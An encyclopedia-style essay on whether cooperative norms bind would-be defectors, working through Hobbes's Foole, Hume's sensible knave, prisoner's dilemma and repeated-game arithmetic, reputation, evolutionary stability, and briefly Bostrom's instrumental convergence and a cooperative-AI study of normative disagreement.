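# Whether cooperative norms can bind agents who are free to defect, and what instrumental convergence can show about morality

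## Cooperative norms and the agent who would rather defect

A norm is a rule of conduct that most members of a group follow and expect one another to follow. Cooperative norms, such as keeping promises, leaving other people's property alone and telling the truth when bargaining, let people deal with one another without constant fighting or checking. Philosophers since antiquity have asked what such norms can offer an agent who would gain by breaking them. The question is hardest for an agent intelligent enough to tell which breaches are safe.

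In May a travelling roofer mends a merchant's leaking roof, and she promises to pay him in September, once she has sold her wool. By September the roof is sound and she has the money, but the roofer has nothing in writing and is about to leave the country for good. She can pay him or keep the money. If she keeps it, she defects, which in game theory means that she breaks a cooperative norm for her own gain while others follow it.

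### The Foole and the sensible knave

Thomas Hobbes called this kind of arrangement a covenant, in which one party delivers its side and leaves the other to perform later, "and in the mean time be trusted" (*Leviathan*, 1651, chapter 14, Toronto Metropolitan University edition). In chapter 15 (Standard Ebooks edition), he makes keeping covenants a law of nature and defines injustice as the failure to keep them. He then introduces an objector, the Foole, who says that there is no justice. *Hobbes's Fool the Insipiens, and the Tyrant-King* (Springborg, 2010) traces the name to the psalm in which the fool says in his heart that there is no God.

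The Foole argues that because each person's survival and contentment are his own business, each has reason to do whatever he thinks will serve them, and keeping or breaking a covenant is "not against reason, when it conduced to one's benefit". He accepts that covenants exist and that people call breaking them unjust, but he doubts that the word gives him any reason to hold back. He presses the point hardest where the prize is large enough to put the winner beyond other people's blame and power. If an heir kills his father to get the crown, the Foole says, people may call the killing unjust, but it cannot be against reason.

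Hobbes narrows the dispute before he replies. If neither party has yet performed and no power stands over them both, he thinks a promise is void as soon as either has fair grounds for suspicion, so there is nothing to break. That leaves cases where one party has already performed or some power can compel performance. The merchant's case is one of these, because the roofer has performed. Hobbes's answer to the Foole depends on the allies that a covenant-breaker stands to lose. Kinch Hoekstra, whose reading Springborg reports and disputes, separates a silent Foole, who merely thinks that injustice can be reasonable, from an explicit one, who announces it. The merchant is silent, which makes her harder to answer, since nobody can shun her for reasoning they never hear.

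A century later David Hume, in the *Conclusion* of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), raised a similar worry about his own theory. He argued that most virtues benefit the person who has them, with justice the one possible exception. Temperance protects health, good manners win company, and kindness is pleasant to feel. But a "sensible knave", he wrote, may think that some particular act of dishonesty would enrich him "without causing any considerable breach in the social union". The knave accepts that honesty is generally the best policy, but he "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions". Hume conceded that anyone who felt this needed an answer would probably find none convincing, and he relied instead on honest people's aversion to treachery.

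The knave is in one way harder to answer than the Foole, because he has nothing against the institution and wants other people to go on paying their debts. Allan, in *Answering the Free-Rider*, objects that Hume tends to offer a choice between justice with its occasional drawbacks and no system of justice at all, when the knave faces no such choice. Scattered violations do not bring down a system of justice. The merchant can therefore have an interest in having the rules without having an interest in always obeying them, because her default will not end the practice of credit in her town.

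Browne (2005), in *Morality and rationality*, treats the Foole and the knave as raising the same question of why rational people should follow moral rules when doing so does not immediately benefit them. Following a rule that disadvantages an agent today may benefit them next year, in which case a patient agent would follow it out of self-interest alone. The roofer's departure and the missing paperwork are meant to rule this out. How often real situations resemble the merchant's is a separate and partly empirical question.

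### A norm that enforces itself

Some norms are not open to the knave's objection. Game theory shows the difference with a table of how well each combination of choices serves each party. Suppose two drivers, A and B, approach each other on a narrow road. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
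| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Choosing which side of the road to drive on is a coordination game, because each driver does best by matching the other. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing strategy alone, and so is both keeping right. It hardly matters which of the two a country has.

David Lewis built his account of social convention on games like this one in *Convention* (1969), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out his definition. Consider a population whose members keep meeting the same kind of situation. A regularity in their behaviour is a convention when:

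- everyone conforms to it;
- everyone expects everyone else to conform;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do;
- the same preference would hold for some alternative regularity that excludes this one.

All of this must also be common knowledge, which means roughly that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The last condition on the list makes a convention arbitrary, and the fourth is the main reason it persists. If everyone else drives on the right, a driver who wants to avoid a crash will do the same, even without police enforcement.

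A custom can hold even when the parties' interests don't fully agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of two people whose telephone call drops. Each would rather the other paid to ring back, but would pay rather than not talk. If the custom is that the original caller rings back, he gets a payoff of 1 and the other gets 2. He may resent this, but he still rings because waiting would get him nothing.

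Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms, since a person who breaks one frustrates other people's preferences as well as her own and can expect their reproach. Margaret Gilbert objected that rational agents could keep such a convention without reproaching anyone or thinking that anyone ought to keep it. Their disagreement makes little difference to the problem of the knave, because the driver has sufficient reason to drive on the right even without reproach.

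### A norm that does not

The merchant and the roofer now face a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each party gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Suppose first that they exchange at the same moment and neither can inspect what the other hands over. She may have filled the purse with gravel instead of coins, and he may have painted over rotten wood instead of building a sound roof.

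| | Roofer cooperates | Roofer defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Merchant cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Merchant defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The merchant's payoff comes first. The four values are, in the usual notation, T = 5 for defecting on a cooperator, R = 3 for mutual cooperation, P = 1 for mutual defection, and S = 0 for cooperating with a defector. The figures are stipulated, and any others in the same order would illustrate the same point.

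If the roof is sound, the merchant gets 5 by cheating and 3 by paying. If it is rotten, she gets 1 by cheating and 0 by paying. She does better by cheating either way, and so does he, so if both reason like this they get 1 each instead of 3. *An Alternative to the Lewisian View of Conventions* states the general result that when the parties play only once, mutual defection is the sole equilibrium. This requires P, the payoff from mutual defection (here 1), to be greater than S, the payoff from cooperating with a defector (here 0). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints a version of the table in which both are 0. A cooperator who faces a defector then gains nothing by switching, so one-sided exploitation is also an equilibrium.

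In the original story the roofer moves first, so by September the merchant knows that he has kept the agreement. Zenzinger's *The Resurgence of the Foole* likewise models the Foole as the party who moves second. The merchant gets 5 if she defects and 3 if she keeps the agreement. The roofer did not foresee that she would defect. If he had foreseen it in May, he would have expected 0 for mending the roof and 1 for leaving it alone, so he would have left it alone. The merchant would then have had 1 as well, so her readiness to defect leaves her worse off whenever others can foresee it.

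### Why the argument for driving on the right does not reach the merchant

A familiar defense of norms does not distinguish between the two games. According to this defense, you do best by keeping a rule because other people keep it, they expect you to keep it, and everyone is better off for having it. Every step holds for the driver. The premises hold about equally well for the merchant, since most people in her town pay their debts, the roofer expects his money, and 3 each is better than 1 each. But the conclusion is false for her, because she gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by keeping the rule.

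Lewis's fourth condition fails here because the merchant prefers not to conform even though everyone else has. More knowledge or trust would not help. A driver keeps right because she is confident that others will, but the merchant's confidence in the roofer gives her no reason to cooperate, since on these figures she gains 1 by defecting when he cheats and 2 when he is honest. Everyone is better off when everybody follows the norm and pays than when nobody does, but no single merchant ever chooses between those two outcomes.

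Rousseau's stag hunt is a different problem that is easily mistaken for this one. Hunters who all go after the stag get 2 each, a hunter who goes after hares gets 1 whatever the others do, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Cooperation can fail there too, but only because the hunters doubt each other. If each is convinced that the others will stay at their posts, each will stay, since 2 beats 1. Many hopeful arguments about cooperation are about this kind of assurance, and they are good arguments where people lack it, but the merchant already has it.

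Actual practices often contain both a coordination game and a prisoner's dilemma, which is probably one reason people confuse the two. Hume's example of a convention was two men rowing a boat, who must keep time to move at all, and he extended the analysis to property and promises. He held that promising depends on a convention about a form of words, by which the speaker expresses a resolution and accepts a penalty for failing to carry it out. The meaning of "I promise" is plausibly a matter of coordination, and the knave accepts it because he needs the words to carry their usual meaning to get his roof mended. Whether to pay in September is a prisoner's dilemma. Money works in much the same way, since everyone gains by accepting the same coins and a forger relies on everyone doing so. Showing that promising rests on convention therefore explains how the merchant came to owe the money, but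 leaves open why she should pay it.

### Three meanings of "bind"

People who disagree about whether the promise binds the merchant may be answering different questions. Hobbes used the word "bind" in more than one way.

To bind an agent can mean to make it comply. Hobbes wrote that "nothing is more easily broken then a mans word", and that the bonds people create by their words get their strength from fear of what follows if they break them. In this sense, the question is what the merchant will do, which depends on causes such as constables, upbringing and habit. A merchant who pays out of habit, without ever having thought about it, is bound in this sense even if paying serves nothing she wants.

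A norm can also bind by giving the agent a reason to comply. Hume asked about our "interested obligation" to virtue, that is, whether anyone who cares about his own happiness does best by practising it. Hobbes says at the end of his chapter that people improperly call the rules of reason laws, since they are only "theorems" about what helps us to survive. Such a theorem gives a reason to anyone who wants to survive. In this sense, the norm binds the merchant if paying would advance her own aims, with everything counted. An agent can have such a reason and still not comply. If the roofer's cousin is the local magistrate, the merchant has a strong reason to pay, but she may cheat the roofer anyway because she has never heard of the cousin.

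Finally, binding an agent can mean obligating it, whatever it wants. Hobbes says that a man who has granted away a right is "obliged, or bound" not to take it back, and that this is his duty. In this sense, the question is whether the merchant wrongs the roofer by keeping the money if nothing will make her pay and paying would serve nothing she cares about. Hobbes allowed one large excuse. He thought the laws of nature always require us to want them kept, but do not always require us to act on them, because a person who performs when nobody else does makes himself "a prey to others". The merchant cannot use this excuse, because the roofer has already done his part.

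The Foole accepts that breaking covenants is called unjust but disputes that this gives him a reason to keep them. Telling him that it is unjust therefore does not answer him, and his argument, even if it is sound, does not show that the merchant owes nothing. Establishing that a norm binds in one sense often does not establish that it binds in the others. A constable at the door makes the merchant pay and gives her a reason to, but he does not show that she would owe the money if he left. A proof that she owes it may not make her pay the roofer.

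### What the agent wants

The payoffs in both tables stand for everything the parties care about, not only money. A decent merchant would pay because she minds cheating people. That makes defecting worth less to her than 5, and perhaps less than 3, in which case she is not in a prisoner's dilemma. The Foole and the knave are a problem because they are better off defecting even after all such concerns are counted.

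It matters both what an agent wants and why. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only because it serves another goal. A merchant may pay her debts as a final goal, because she wants to be honest. Or she may pay them instrumentally, to keep her credit good, and that motive lasts only as long as her credit depends on paying.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, a paper about the motives of artificial agents, Bostrom (2012) combined this distinction with two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could occur with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals, such as their own survival.

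Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which he distinguishes from any richer idea of being reasonable. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational, yet he could be excellent at planning his life. Likewise, if orthogonality is right, making the knave cleverer need not give him the aversion to treachery on which Hume relied. Whether the knave is irrational in some further sense remains open.

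Instrumental convergence looks more promising for the defender of norms. If keeping promises helped with almost any final goal, agents who cared nothing for roofers would still usually have a reason to pay them. But the knave already agrees that honesty is a good general rule, and he asks why he should follow it in the exceptions.

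## Repeated dealings and the chance of being caught

Hobbes thought he could answer the Foole even about the exceptions. In *Of Other Lawes of Nature*, the fifteenth chapter of *Leviathan*, he first argues that an act that foreseeably tends to a man's own destruction is unreasonable even if a lucky accident saves him. He then argues that where no common power keeps the peace, nobody can stay alive by their own strength or wit alone, so everyone needs confederates. A man who breaks his covenant, and thereby declares that he thinks this reasonable, "cannot be received into any Society" for peace and defense unless its members make a mistake about him. They may well make one, but he cannot reasonably count on it. Hobbes argues similarly that a usurper who succeeds in seizing a crown could not reasonably have expected to, and that his success teaches others to try the same against him.

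The argument is weakest where it moves from breaking a covenant to declaring something about it, since a silent Foole like the merchant declares nothing. Robson (2015), in *Two Psychological Defenses of Hobbes's Claim Against the "Fool"*, calls such a Foole covert and thinks the Foole most worth answering is covert and has a long future ahead of him. A man with three months to live may have little to fear from losing his reputation.

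Robson also quotes the objection to Hobbes that he finds most compelling, the philosopher Gregory Kavka's argument that breaking a covenant is rational if the chance of discovery is small enough and the gain is large enough. Lecture notes for the University of Michigan's *Philosophy 433* suggest that Hobbes does not claim that keeping a covenant is always in a person's best interest. Lovett, in *Hobbes's reply to the fool and the prudence of self-binding*, instead reads the reply as an unfinished argument that binding oneself in advance is prudent. But if the reply is about what the merchant stands to lose, simple arithmetic shows how small the chance of discovery and how large the gain must be for Kavka's objection to succeed.

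### How much future it takes

Suppose the merchant and the roofer deal every year, with the payoffs already given (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0). After each deal, they will deal again with probability w. The roofer cooperates until one of them defects, and then always defects. *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, calls this the Grim Strategy.

If the merchant always pays, her expected total is

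R + wR + w²R + … = R/(1 − w).

If she defects now, she gets T once. The roofer then defects every time, so the best she can do is to defect as well and take P in each later deal. Her expected total is

T + wP/(1 − w).

Paying is at least as good as defecting when R/(1 − w) ≥ T + wP/(1 − w), which simplifies to

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these payoffs the right-hand side is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. If w is 0.9, honesty is worth 30 to her and defecting 14. If w is 0.3, honesty is worth about 4.3 and defecting about 5.4, so she defects.

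In *The Invisible Foole*, Vanderschraaf (2009) models Hobbes's reply this way and states the condition as a number of deals. With the figures here, the merchant must expect at least two deals, counting the present one, and she expects exactly two when w = 0.5.

In the original story the roofer is leaving the country, so the probability that these two will meet again is zero. Hobbes's reply therefore depends on other people. Vanderschraaf imagines a community in which everyone follows what he calls the Humean strategy, performing their side of a deal with partners who have never cheated an innocent partner and refusing to perform with those who have. The roofer's departure then makes no difference, as long as the baker and the carter learn what the merchant did. For the merchant, w becomes the probability of another deal with anyone in the town. The reply also works only if she needs these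 people, and a sufficiently powerful agent might not.

### The chance that others find out

So far everyone has seen the defection. Let d be the probability that others find out about a particular defection and shut the merchant out for good. If they do not find out, life goes on as before. By defecting she gains T − R at once. If they find out, she loses R − P in every later deal, and she can expect w/(1 − w) later deals. Honesty pays when the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

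d × w(R − P)/(1 − w) ≥ T − R, or d ≥ (1 − w)(T − R)/(w(R − P)).

At w = 0.9 this comes to 0.2/1.8, so about an 11% chance of being caught is enough to make her pay. At w = 0.5 it comes to 1, so she pays only if nonpayment is certain to be discovered. The town therefore has to be better at detecting nonpayment when she expects fewer future dealings.

Hobbes envisaged a harsher penalty than the loss of profitable trade, since he thought a man cast out of society "perisheth". The worse life is outside, the lower the required d. If exclusion left the merchant with −9 per period instead of 1, a chance of discovery of just under 2% would deter her at w = 0.9. This may be why the reply seemed stronger to Hobbes than it does to readers who live among courts and strangers. Even a slight risk of losing one's allies is frightening in a state of war, whereas a merchant who loses her neighbours' trust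 can often move to another town.

The knave will reply that d, the chance of being caught, varies from one occasion to the next. A town may expose half of all cheats, but that average includes the clumsy and the desperate, and he cheats only when he thinks the risk is far lower. At w = 0.9 and a 2% chance of discovery each time, a merchant who cheated at every opportunity could expect a total of about 44, against 30 for honesty.

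She has to be right about the 2%, though. Suppose she is 90% sure that the risk is 2% but allows a 10% chance that she has overlooked something and discovery is certain. Her overall risk is then 11.8%, just enough to make honesty the better choice. Most people who think they have found a safe exception should probably allow for at least that much error. This is a good argument against ordinary cheats, but it gets weaker as the agent gets better at judging risks.

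Robson tries to extend Hobbes's reply to covert cheats by appealing to their psychology. He argues that early breaches cause deep guilt, that further breaches add to it, and that a cheat who becomes numb to it will cheat more often and so run a much higher total risk of exposure. This is a plausible description of many people. But the payoffs already include any guilt, and neither part of the argument applies to a merchant who feels none and cheats rarely enough to keep her total risk low.

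### The exceptional opportunity

Even certain discovery does not always deter. Suppose that a neighbour leaves a chest of silver with the merchant while he travels. If she takes it, everyone will know, and nobody will deal honestly with her again. Call the value of the chest X. At w = 0.9, returning it and staying honest is worth 30 in all. Keeping it is worth X now plus 9 from a future of mutual defection, so keeping it pays if X is more than 21. In general, she keeps it if

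X > R + w(R − P)/(1 − w).

The table gives this threshold beside the minimum chance of discovery for an ordinary temptation worth 5.

| Probability of another deal (w) | Later deals she can expect | Chance of discovery that deters an ordinary defection | Single temptation that pays despite certain discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 100% | more than 5 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 33% | more than 9 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 11% | more than 21 |
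| 0.99 | 99 | 1% | more than 201 |

If discovery is uncertain, a smaller temptation is enough to make defection worthwhile. At w = 0.9 and an even chance of discovery, any temptation worth more than 12 is enough. A longer future raises this threshold, but as long as w is below 1, some temptation is large enough to exceed it.

The Foole's example of killing for a crown was of this kind. Hobbes answered that a usurper cannot reasonably expect to succeed. That is often true, but it doesn't address cases where the usurper is likely to succeed. In practice, people limit how much anyone can gain from a single defection. A roofer who doubts his customer can ask for payment after each stage of the work, so that she never owes him enough to make defaulting worth the damage to her reputation.

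### When both parties know which deal is the last

The argument from the future also requires that another deal always be possible. A constant w guarantees this, because the chance of another deal is the same after every deal. Suppose instead that the roofer will retire after ten more jobs and both parties know it. In the tenth deal neither has future deals to protect, so they face a single prisoner's dilemma and both defect. They can foresee this in the ninth deal, and since nothing they do then will change the tenth, they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth either. The same reasoning applies to the eighth deal, the seventh, and so on back to the first, so they defect in all ten and end up with 10 each instead of the 30 they would have had by cooperating.

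*How do we really escape Prisoners' Dilemmas?*, a forum post, describes the same unravelling as a competition between strategies. Tit for tat cooperates first and then copies the other party's last move. A variant that defects in the final round does better than tit for tat. Once that variant is common, another that defects in the final two rounds does better still, and so on until strategies defect from the first round.

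Vanderschraaf reports an argument by Kavka and the philosopher Brian Skyrms that cooperation can unravel even if the parties know only an upper bound on the number of deals. For example, nobody will live to make a million bargains. If this is common knowledge, along with everyone's rationality and the structure of the game, the last possible bargain is a one-off and the unravelling can start there. Skyrms concludes that Hobbes's reply depends on what people know about one another. Rational people who lack common knowledge of a bound cannot start this reasoning, and they may go on cooperating to everyone's benefit.

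Some critics reject the argument even for ideal reasoners. Suppose the merchant and the roofer have cooperated for four years, even though, by the argument, rational players would have defected from the start. The roofer might conclude that the merchant does not reason as expected, and then he can no longer be sure that she will defect in the fifth year. *Backward-Induction Arguments* (2022) explains that these critics accept that the players are in fact rational but deny that they would still expect defection after a run of cooperation. The paper restores the argument by strengthening its assumptions to also cover what would be true if the players had cooperated. It adds that the implications for ordinary, imperfect players are limited.

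According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Howard Raiffa ran informal experiments, mentioned in a 1951 report, in which neither "tutored" nor "untutored" subjects behaved as backward reasoning would suggest. So partners who know when their dealings will end do not always defect from the start. Defection is more likely near the end, when the parties need little foresight to see that they have nothing left to lose.

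### How a community identifies a cheat

The Humean strategy requires people to know who has cheated whom. Vanderschraaf thinks Hobbes and Hume both passed over this difficulty. In Michihiro Kandori's model of community enforcement, parties show each other accurate credentials when they meet, and no one forges them. In a computer simulation by Gaylord and D'Andria, agents swapped blacklists of known cheats, and over time those who followed the Humean strategy did better than the cheats. But every blacklist was truthful. When Vanderschraaf let cheats list their innocent victims, the cheats did better, because honest agents began punishing the wrong people.

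The merchant could do the same by telling the town, before anyone asks, that the roofer took her money and left the job half done. He has gone, he has no written contract, and her reputation is better than a stranger's, so gossip protects her. Vanderschraaf's remedy is institutions, such as credit bureaus, that make reliable information common knowledge, but they work only while most of the reports they receive are accurate. Course notes from Pomona College also say that the reputation argument works best in small groups, and that in a small enough group, cheating may break down the conventions even if nobody identifies the culprit.

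### The Invisible Foole

Vanderschraaf then asks what Hobbes could say to someone who never gets caught. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to kill the king and take the kingdom. Vanderschraaf gives the Foole this ring and the power to look like someone else. The Invisible Foole can make a covenant disguised as another man, receive the other side's performance, and vanish when his own turn comes, so that the victim blames the man the Foole impersonated.

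Plato answered that injustice corrupts the soul, and that a corrupt soul is the worst misfortune a person can suffer. This does not persuade the Invisible Foole, who cares only about external goods such as money and other people's labour, and who does not fear God. His only possible reason to keep covenants is that he will lose other people's cooperation if he breaks them. Nobody owns a ring of invisibility, but Vanderschraaf points out that a masked robber or a thief with a stolen credit card number comes fairly close.

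He offers two replies, each built on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which members of a community meet changing partners. In both, people start from a forgiving rule. An ordinary cheat regains good standing by cooperating once after the offence, and until then innocent partners may defect against him without blame.

In the first reply, the community discovers a past user of the ring with probability q in each period, perhaps because the ring's power has run out. The community forgives ordinary cheats but never forgives anyone it discovers to have cheated with a ring. Vanderschraaf shows that if q and the probability of future dealings are both high enough, it is an equilibrium for everyone to follow this rule, and the Invisible Foole does worse by using the ring than by keeping his covenants.

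Because the punishment is permanent, offences after the first add nothing to the punishment he risks. He therefore has to compare always cheating with never cheating. On the payoffs used above, with w = 0.9 and partners who cooperate with him until he is exposed, never cheating gives him more if q is above about 11%.

The reply assumes that the defector is likely to be caught while he still has future dealings to lose, and that getting caught will reveal what he did earlier. It also assumes that people will refuse to deal with him ever again, although they may lose something too by refusing a useful partner. Vanderschraaf mentions the Melians' warning that Athens might one day be helpless itself and suffer for how it treated them. But he admits that such cases are weak evidence that communities would develop such a severe rule.

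The second reply assumes that the ring always works. The community can then never punish the Foole directly, but it may stop cooperating with anyone. Each member starts with the forgiving rule. Whenever a member meets a partner who cheats without excuse, there is some probability that the member loses patience and defects against everybody from then on. The people this member defects against may lose patience too, and the collapse spreads until nobody keeps covenants and the Foole has nobody left to exploit. Vanderschraaf shows that if future dealings are likely enough, this too is an equilibrium in which the Foole does better by keeping his covenants.

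This depends on how likely one offence is to bring cooperation down. If an offence caused an immediate and total collapse with some probability, that probability would replace d in the earlier formula, and at w = 0.9 it would have to be at least 11%. It would have to be higher still if the collapse were gradual, since the Foole could go on cheating while it spread. One theft might plausibly carry that much risk in an isolated village of thirty people. In a town of several thousand the probability is surely far lower, as Allan argued against Hume about scattered violations. The merchant is safer still, because the roofer who has lost faith leaves for another country.

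The second reply also involves a trade-off. People who give up on one another easily deter theft well, but an honest mistake can make them stop cooperating just as a theft can. More patient people keep cooperating through mistakes but give the Foole less to fear. Vanderschraaf himself calls both replies inconclusive. They show that an agent who can hide its offences may have a self-interested reason to behave justly if its neighbours have the right habits, but he concedes that the Foole has no prior reason to expect such neighbours.

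### What repetition can sustain

Hobbes wanted to show that a rational person must keep covenants. The models show only that a rational person can keep them, a difference Skyrms emphasized. If everyone in a repeated prisoner's dilemma always defects, nobody gains by switching to cooperation, since a lone cooperator gets 0 instead of 1. Mutual defection is therefore an equilibrium no matter how long the game continues.

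Many other patterns are equilibria. A family of results known as the folk theorem describes them, and Vanderschraaf traces the first proof to John Nash in 1950. If some pattern of play would give each party an average payoff above the least the others could hold it to, and future dealings are likely enough, then some equilibrium of the repeated game yields those averages. In the merchant's game, each party can always secure 1 by defecting, so a stable rule can produce any reachable pair of averages in which both get more than 1.

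This includes some unfair rules. Suppose that by custom the merchant pays the roofer one year and cheats him the next, while he does sound work every year, and that if either departs from the custom, both defect forever. She averages 4 and he averages 1.5. At w = 0.9, in a year when she is due to cheat him, accepting it is worth about 14.2 to the roofer, and refusing is worth 10. In a year when she is due to pay, honest work is worth about 15.8 to him, and cheating her is worth 14. So he keeps to the custom even though she exploits him, and she keeps to it because she benefits. No alternative would make either of them better off without making the other worse off. The prospect of future dealings gives the roofer a reason to accept exploitation, just as it gave the merchant a reason to pay her debts.

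Repetition can therefore give an agent a reason to comply with whichever rule its neighbours already enforce, but it does not select the rule. If they enforce none, the agent has no such reason. Vanderschraaf describes a community whose members perform every covenant no matter what others do. As long as nobody cheats, this community looks exactly like one that follows the Humean strategy, but the Foole's best policy in it is to cheat everyone.

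### Disagreement over which norm to follow

Many cooperative rules can be stable, so parties who all want to cooperate may still fail because they expect different rules. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem with artificial agents. Its simplest example is a game in which two players want to attend the same concert.

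| | Second player picks Bach | Second player picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **First player picks Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First player picks Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Neither player can gain by going to a different concert from the other, so neither is tempted to defect as in the prisoner's dilemma. They can still disagree about what is fair. Under a utilitarian norm, which maximises the total payoff, they choose Bach, because the total is 5 rather than 4. Under an egalitarian norm, which maximises the worse-off player's payoff, they choose Stravinsky, because that payoff is 2 rather than 1. Both norms are impartial, in that neither favours a player for being first or second. If each player follows a different norm, they go to different concerts and both get nothing.

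Repetition can make this worse, because a party that expects one norm may mistake obedience to another for cheating. Stastny and colleagues tested agents in a grid game where two players can collect a coin together. Always doing so gives the highest total payoff but benefits one player more than the other. There is also a second coin that only one of them can take. Under a norm that gives weight to equality, the less favoured player may sometimes take this coin without provoking retaliation. The agents were variants of tit for tat, each trained to follow one norm and punish departures from it. Some of them classified a partner's moves as defection and punished them, although the partner was following a different impartial norm.

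The researchers trained the agents separately, paired them, and scored each pair on a scale from 0 (failure to cooperate) to 1 (the best result under one of the norms in use). Two utilitarian agents scored 0.82 and two inequality-averse agents scored 0.95. A mixed pair scored 0.12 when the utilitarian agent was in the first position and 0.92 when it was in the second, probably because the game favours one position. If the favoured player is willing to share and the other doesn't ask for a share, they don't conflict even though their norms differ.

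Stastny and colleagues got better results with more flexible agents, which accepted either norm and punished a partner only if it followed neither. In the pairing that had scored 0.12, making the inequality-averse agent flexible raised the score to 0.69, and making the utilitarian agent flexible instead raised it to 0.91.

A merchant and a roofer can misread each other in the same way. Suppose a storm damages a half-finished roof, and the merchant withholds part of the payment because she thinks they should share the loss. The roofer thinks the owner bears such losses, so he believes she has cheated him. If he follows the Grim Strategy, their dealings are over, though neither meant to defect. A roofer willing to accept either rule would avoid the quarrel, but he would also bear part of the loss whenever a customer insisted on sharing it. Stastny and colleagues found the same weakness in their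 flexible agents, which followed the partner's norm whenever the partner would accept no other.

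## Evolutionary stability and the punishment of defectors

So far the merchant and the roofer have chosen their strategies by working out the consequences, but a strategy can also spread without anyone doing this. If merchants who pay their debts prosper, their children and apprentices may copy them, and paying debts will become more common even if nobody knows why it helps. Evolutionary game theory studies this process, mainly to find out which strategies will persist in a population. It measures a strategy's payoff by how many copies the strategy leaves, through offspring or imitation.

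In a 1973 paper, John Maynard Smith and George Price tried to explain why fighting animals often hold back from injuring each other. They looked for an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that no rare alternative can displace once it is common. Maynard Smith credited Price with the idea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory*.

To state the definition exactly, let V(A, B) be the total payoff to someone who plays strategy A against someone who plays B. Strategy A is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy B, one of these conditions holds:

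- V(A, A) > V(B, A);
- V(A, A) = V(B, A), and V(A, B) > V(B, B).

While B is rare, almost everyone's partner plays A, so A's stability usually depends on whether A or B does better against A. If they do equally well, A is stable only if it does better than B against the few B players.

Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, define an evolutionarily stable strategy more loosely, as one where no mutant can do better when everyone adopts it. Under this wording, a strategy is still stable if a mutant does equally well, but under the formal definition it may not be. Whether cooperation counts as stable depends on how one treats such ties.

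### Tit for tat against constant defection

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked game theorists to submit strategies to play one another in a computer tournament of 200-round prisoner's dilemmas. The winner was tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) re-analysed the data in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* and concluded that this success depended on the tournament's design, payoffs and criterion for winning. García and Traulsen (2025) point out in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* that tit for tat can't win a single match, because it never defects more often than its partner.

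In 1981 Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton made a more general case by asking how tit for tat would do in an evolving population. With the merchant's payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0) and a probability of another deal, w, of 0.9, two tit for tat players get 30 each and a constant defector gets 14 from a tit for tat player, as under the Grim Strategy. The tit for tat player gets 0 from the defector in the first deal and 1 in every later deal, a total of 9. Two constant defectors get 10 each.

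| Payoff to the player in the row | Against tit for tat | Against constant defection |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | 30 | 9 |
| **Constant defection** | 14 | 10 |

Neither tit for tat nor defection can spread where almost everyone plays the other. A rare defector among tit for tat players gets 14 while his neighbours each get 30, and a rare tit for tat player among defectors gets 9 while her neighbours each get 10.

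If tit for tat players make up a share p of the population and people meet at random, a tit for tat player averages 30p + 9(1 − p) and a defector averages 14p + 10(1 − p). These averages are equal when p = 1/17, so tit for tat needs only slightly more than that share, about 6% of the population, to spread.

Axelrod and Hamilton thought that even a smaller group could start to spread if its members dealt with one another often enough. A tit for tat player who meets other tit for tat players in a share k of her deals gets an average payoff of 9 + 21k. The defectors around her hardly ever meet her group, so they still get about 10. She does better than the defectors if k is more than 1/21, so a few families could start to spread by doing only 5% of their trade with one another.

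Once tit for tat is common, it also resists subtler strategies. Someone who alternates between defecting and cooperating gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on against it, for a total of about 26. On these payoffs, no rare strategy can do better against tit for tat than tit for tat itself as long as w is at least 2/3. Tit for tat is still not evolutionarily stable, although this result seemed to imply that it was. The review *Game theory in biology* notes that biologists soon realised this.

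### How unconditional cooperators let defectors back in

Tit for tat is not evolutionarily stable, because an unconditional cooperator does just as well. She gets 30 against a tit for tat player, the same as two tit for tat players get from each other. A tit for tat player also gets 30 against her, the same as two unconditional cooperators get from each other. Both of the formal conditions for stability therefore fail.

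Unconditional cooperators can become more common by chance when no one defects. In a town that has not seen a cheat for fifty years, traders who would never retaliate do as well as those who would. A defector gets 14 from a tit for tat player but 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 from an unconditional cooperator. Once unconditional cooperators exceed 4/9 of the population, he averages more than the 30 that everyone else gets, and defection can spread through a town that would have resisted it a generation earlier.

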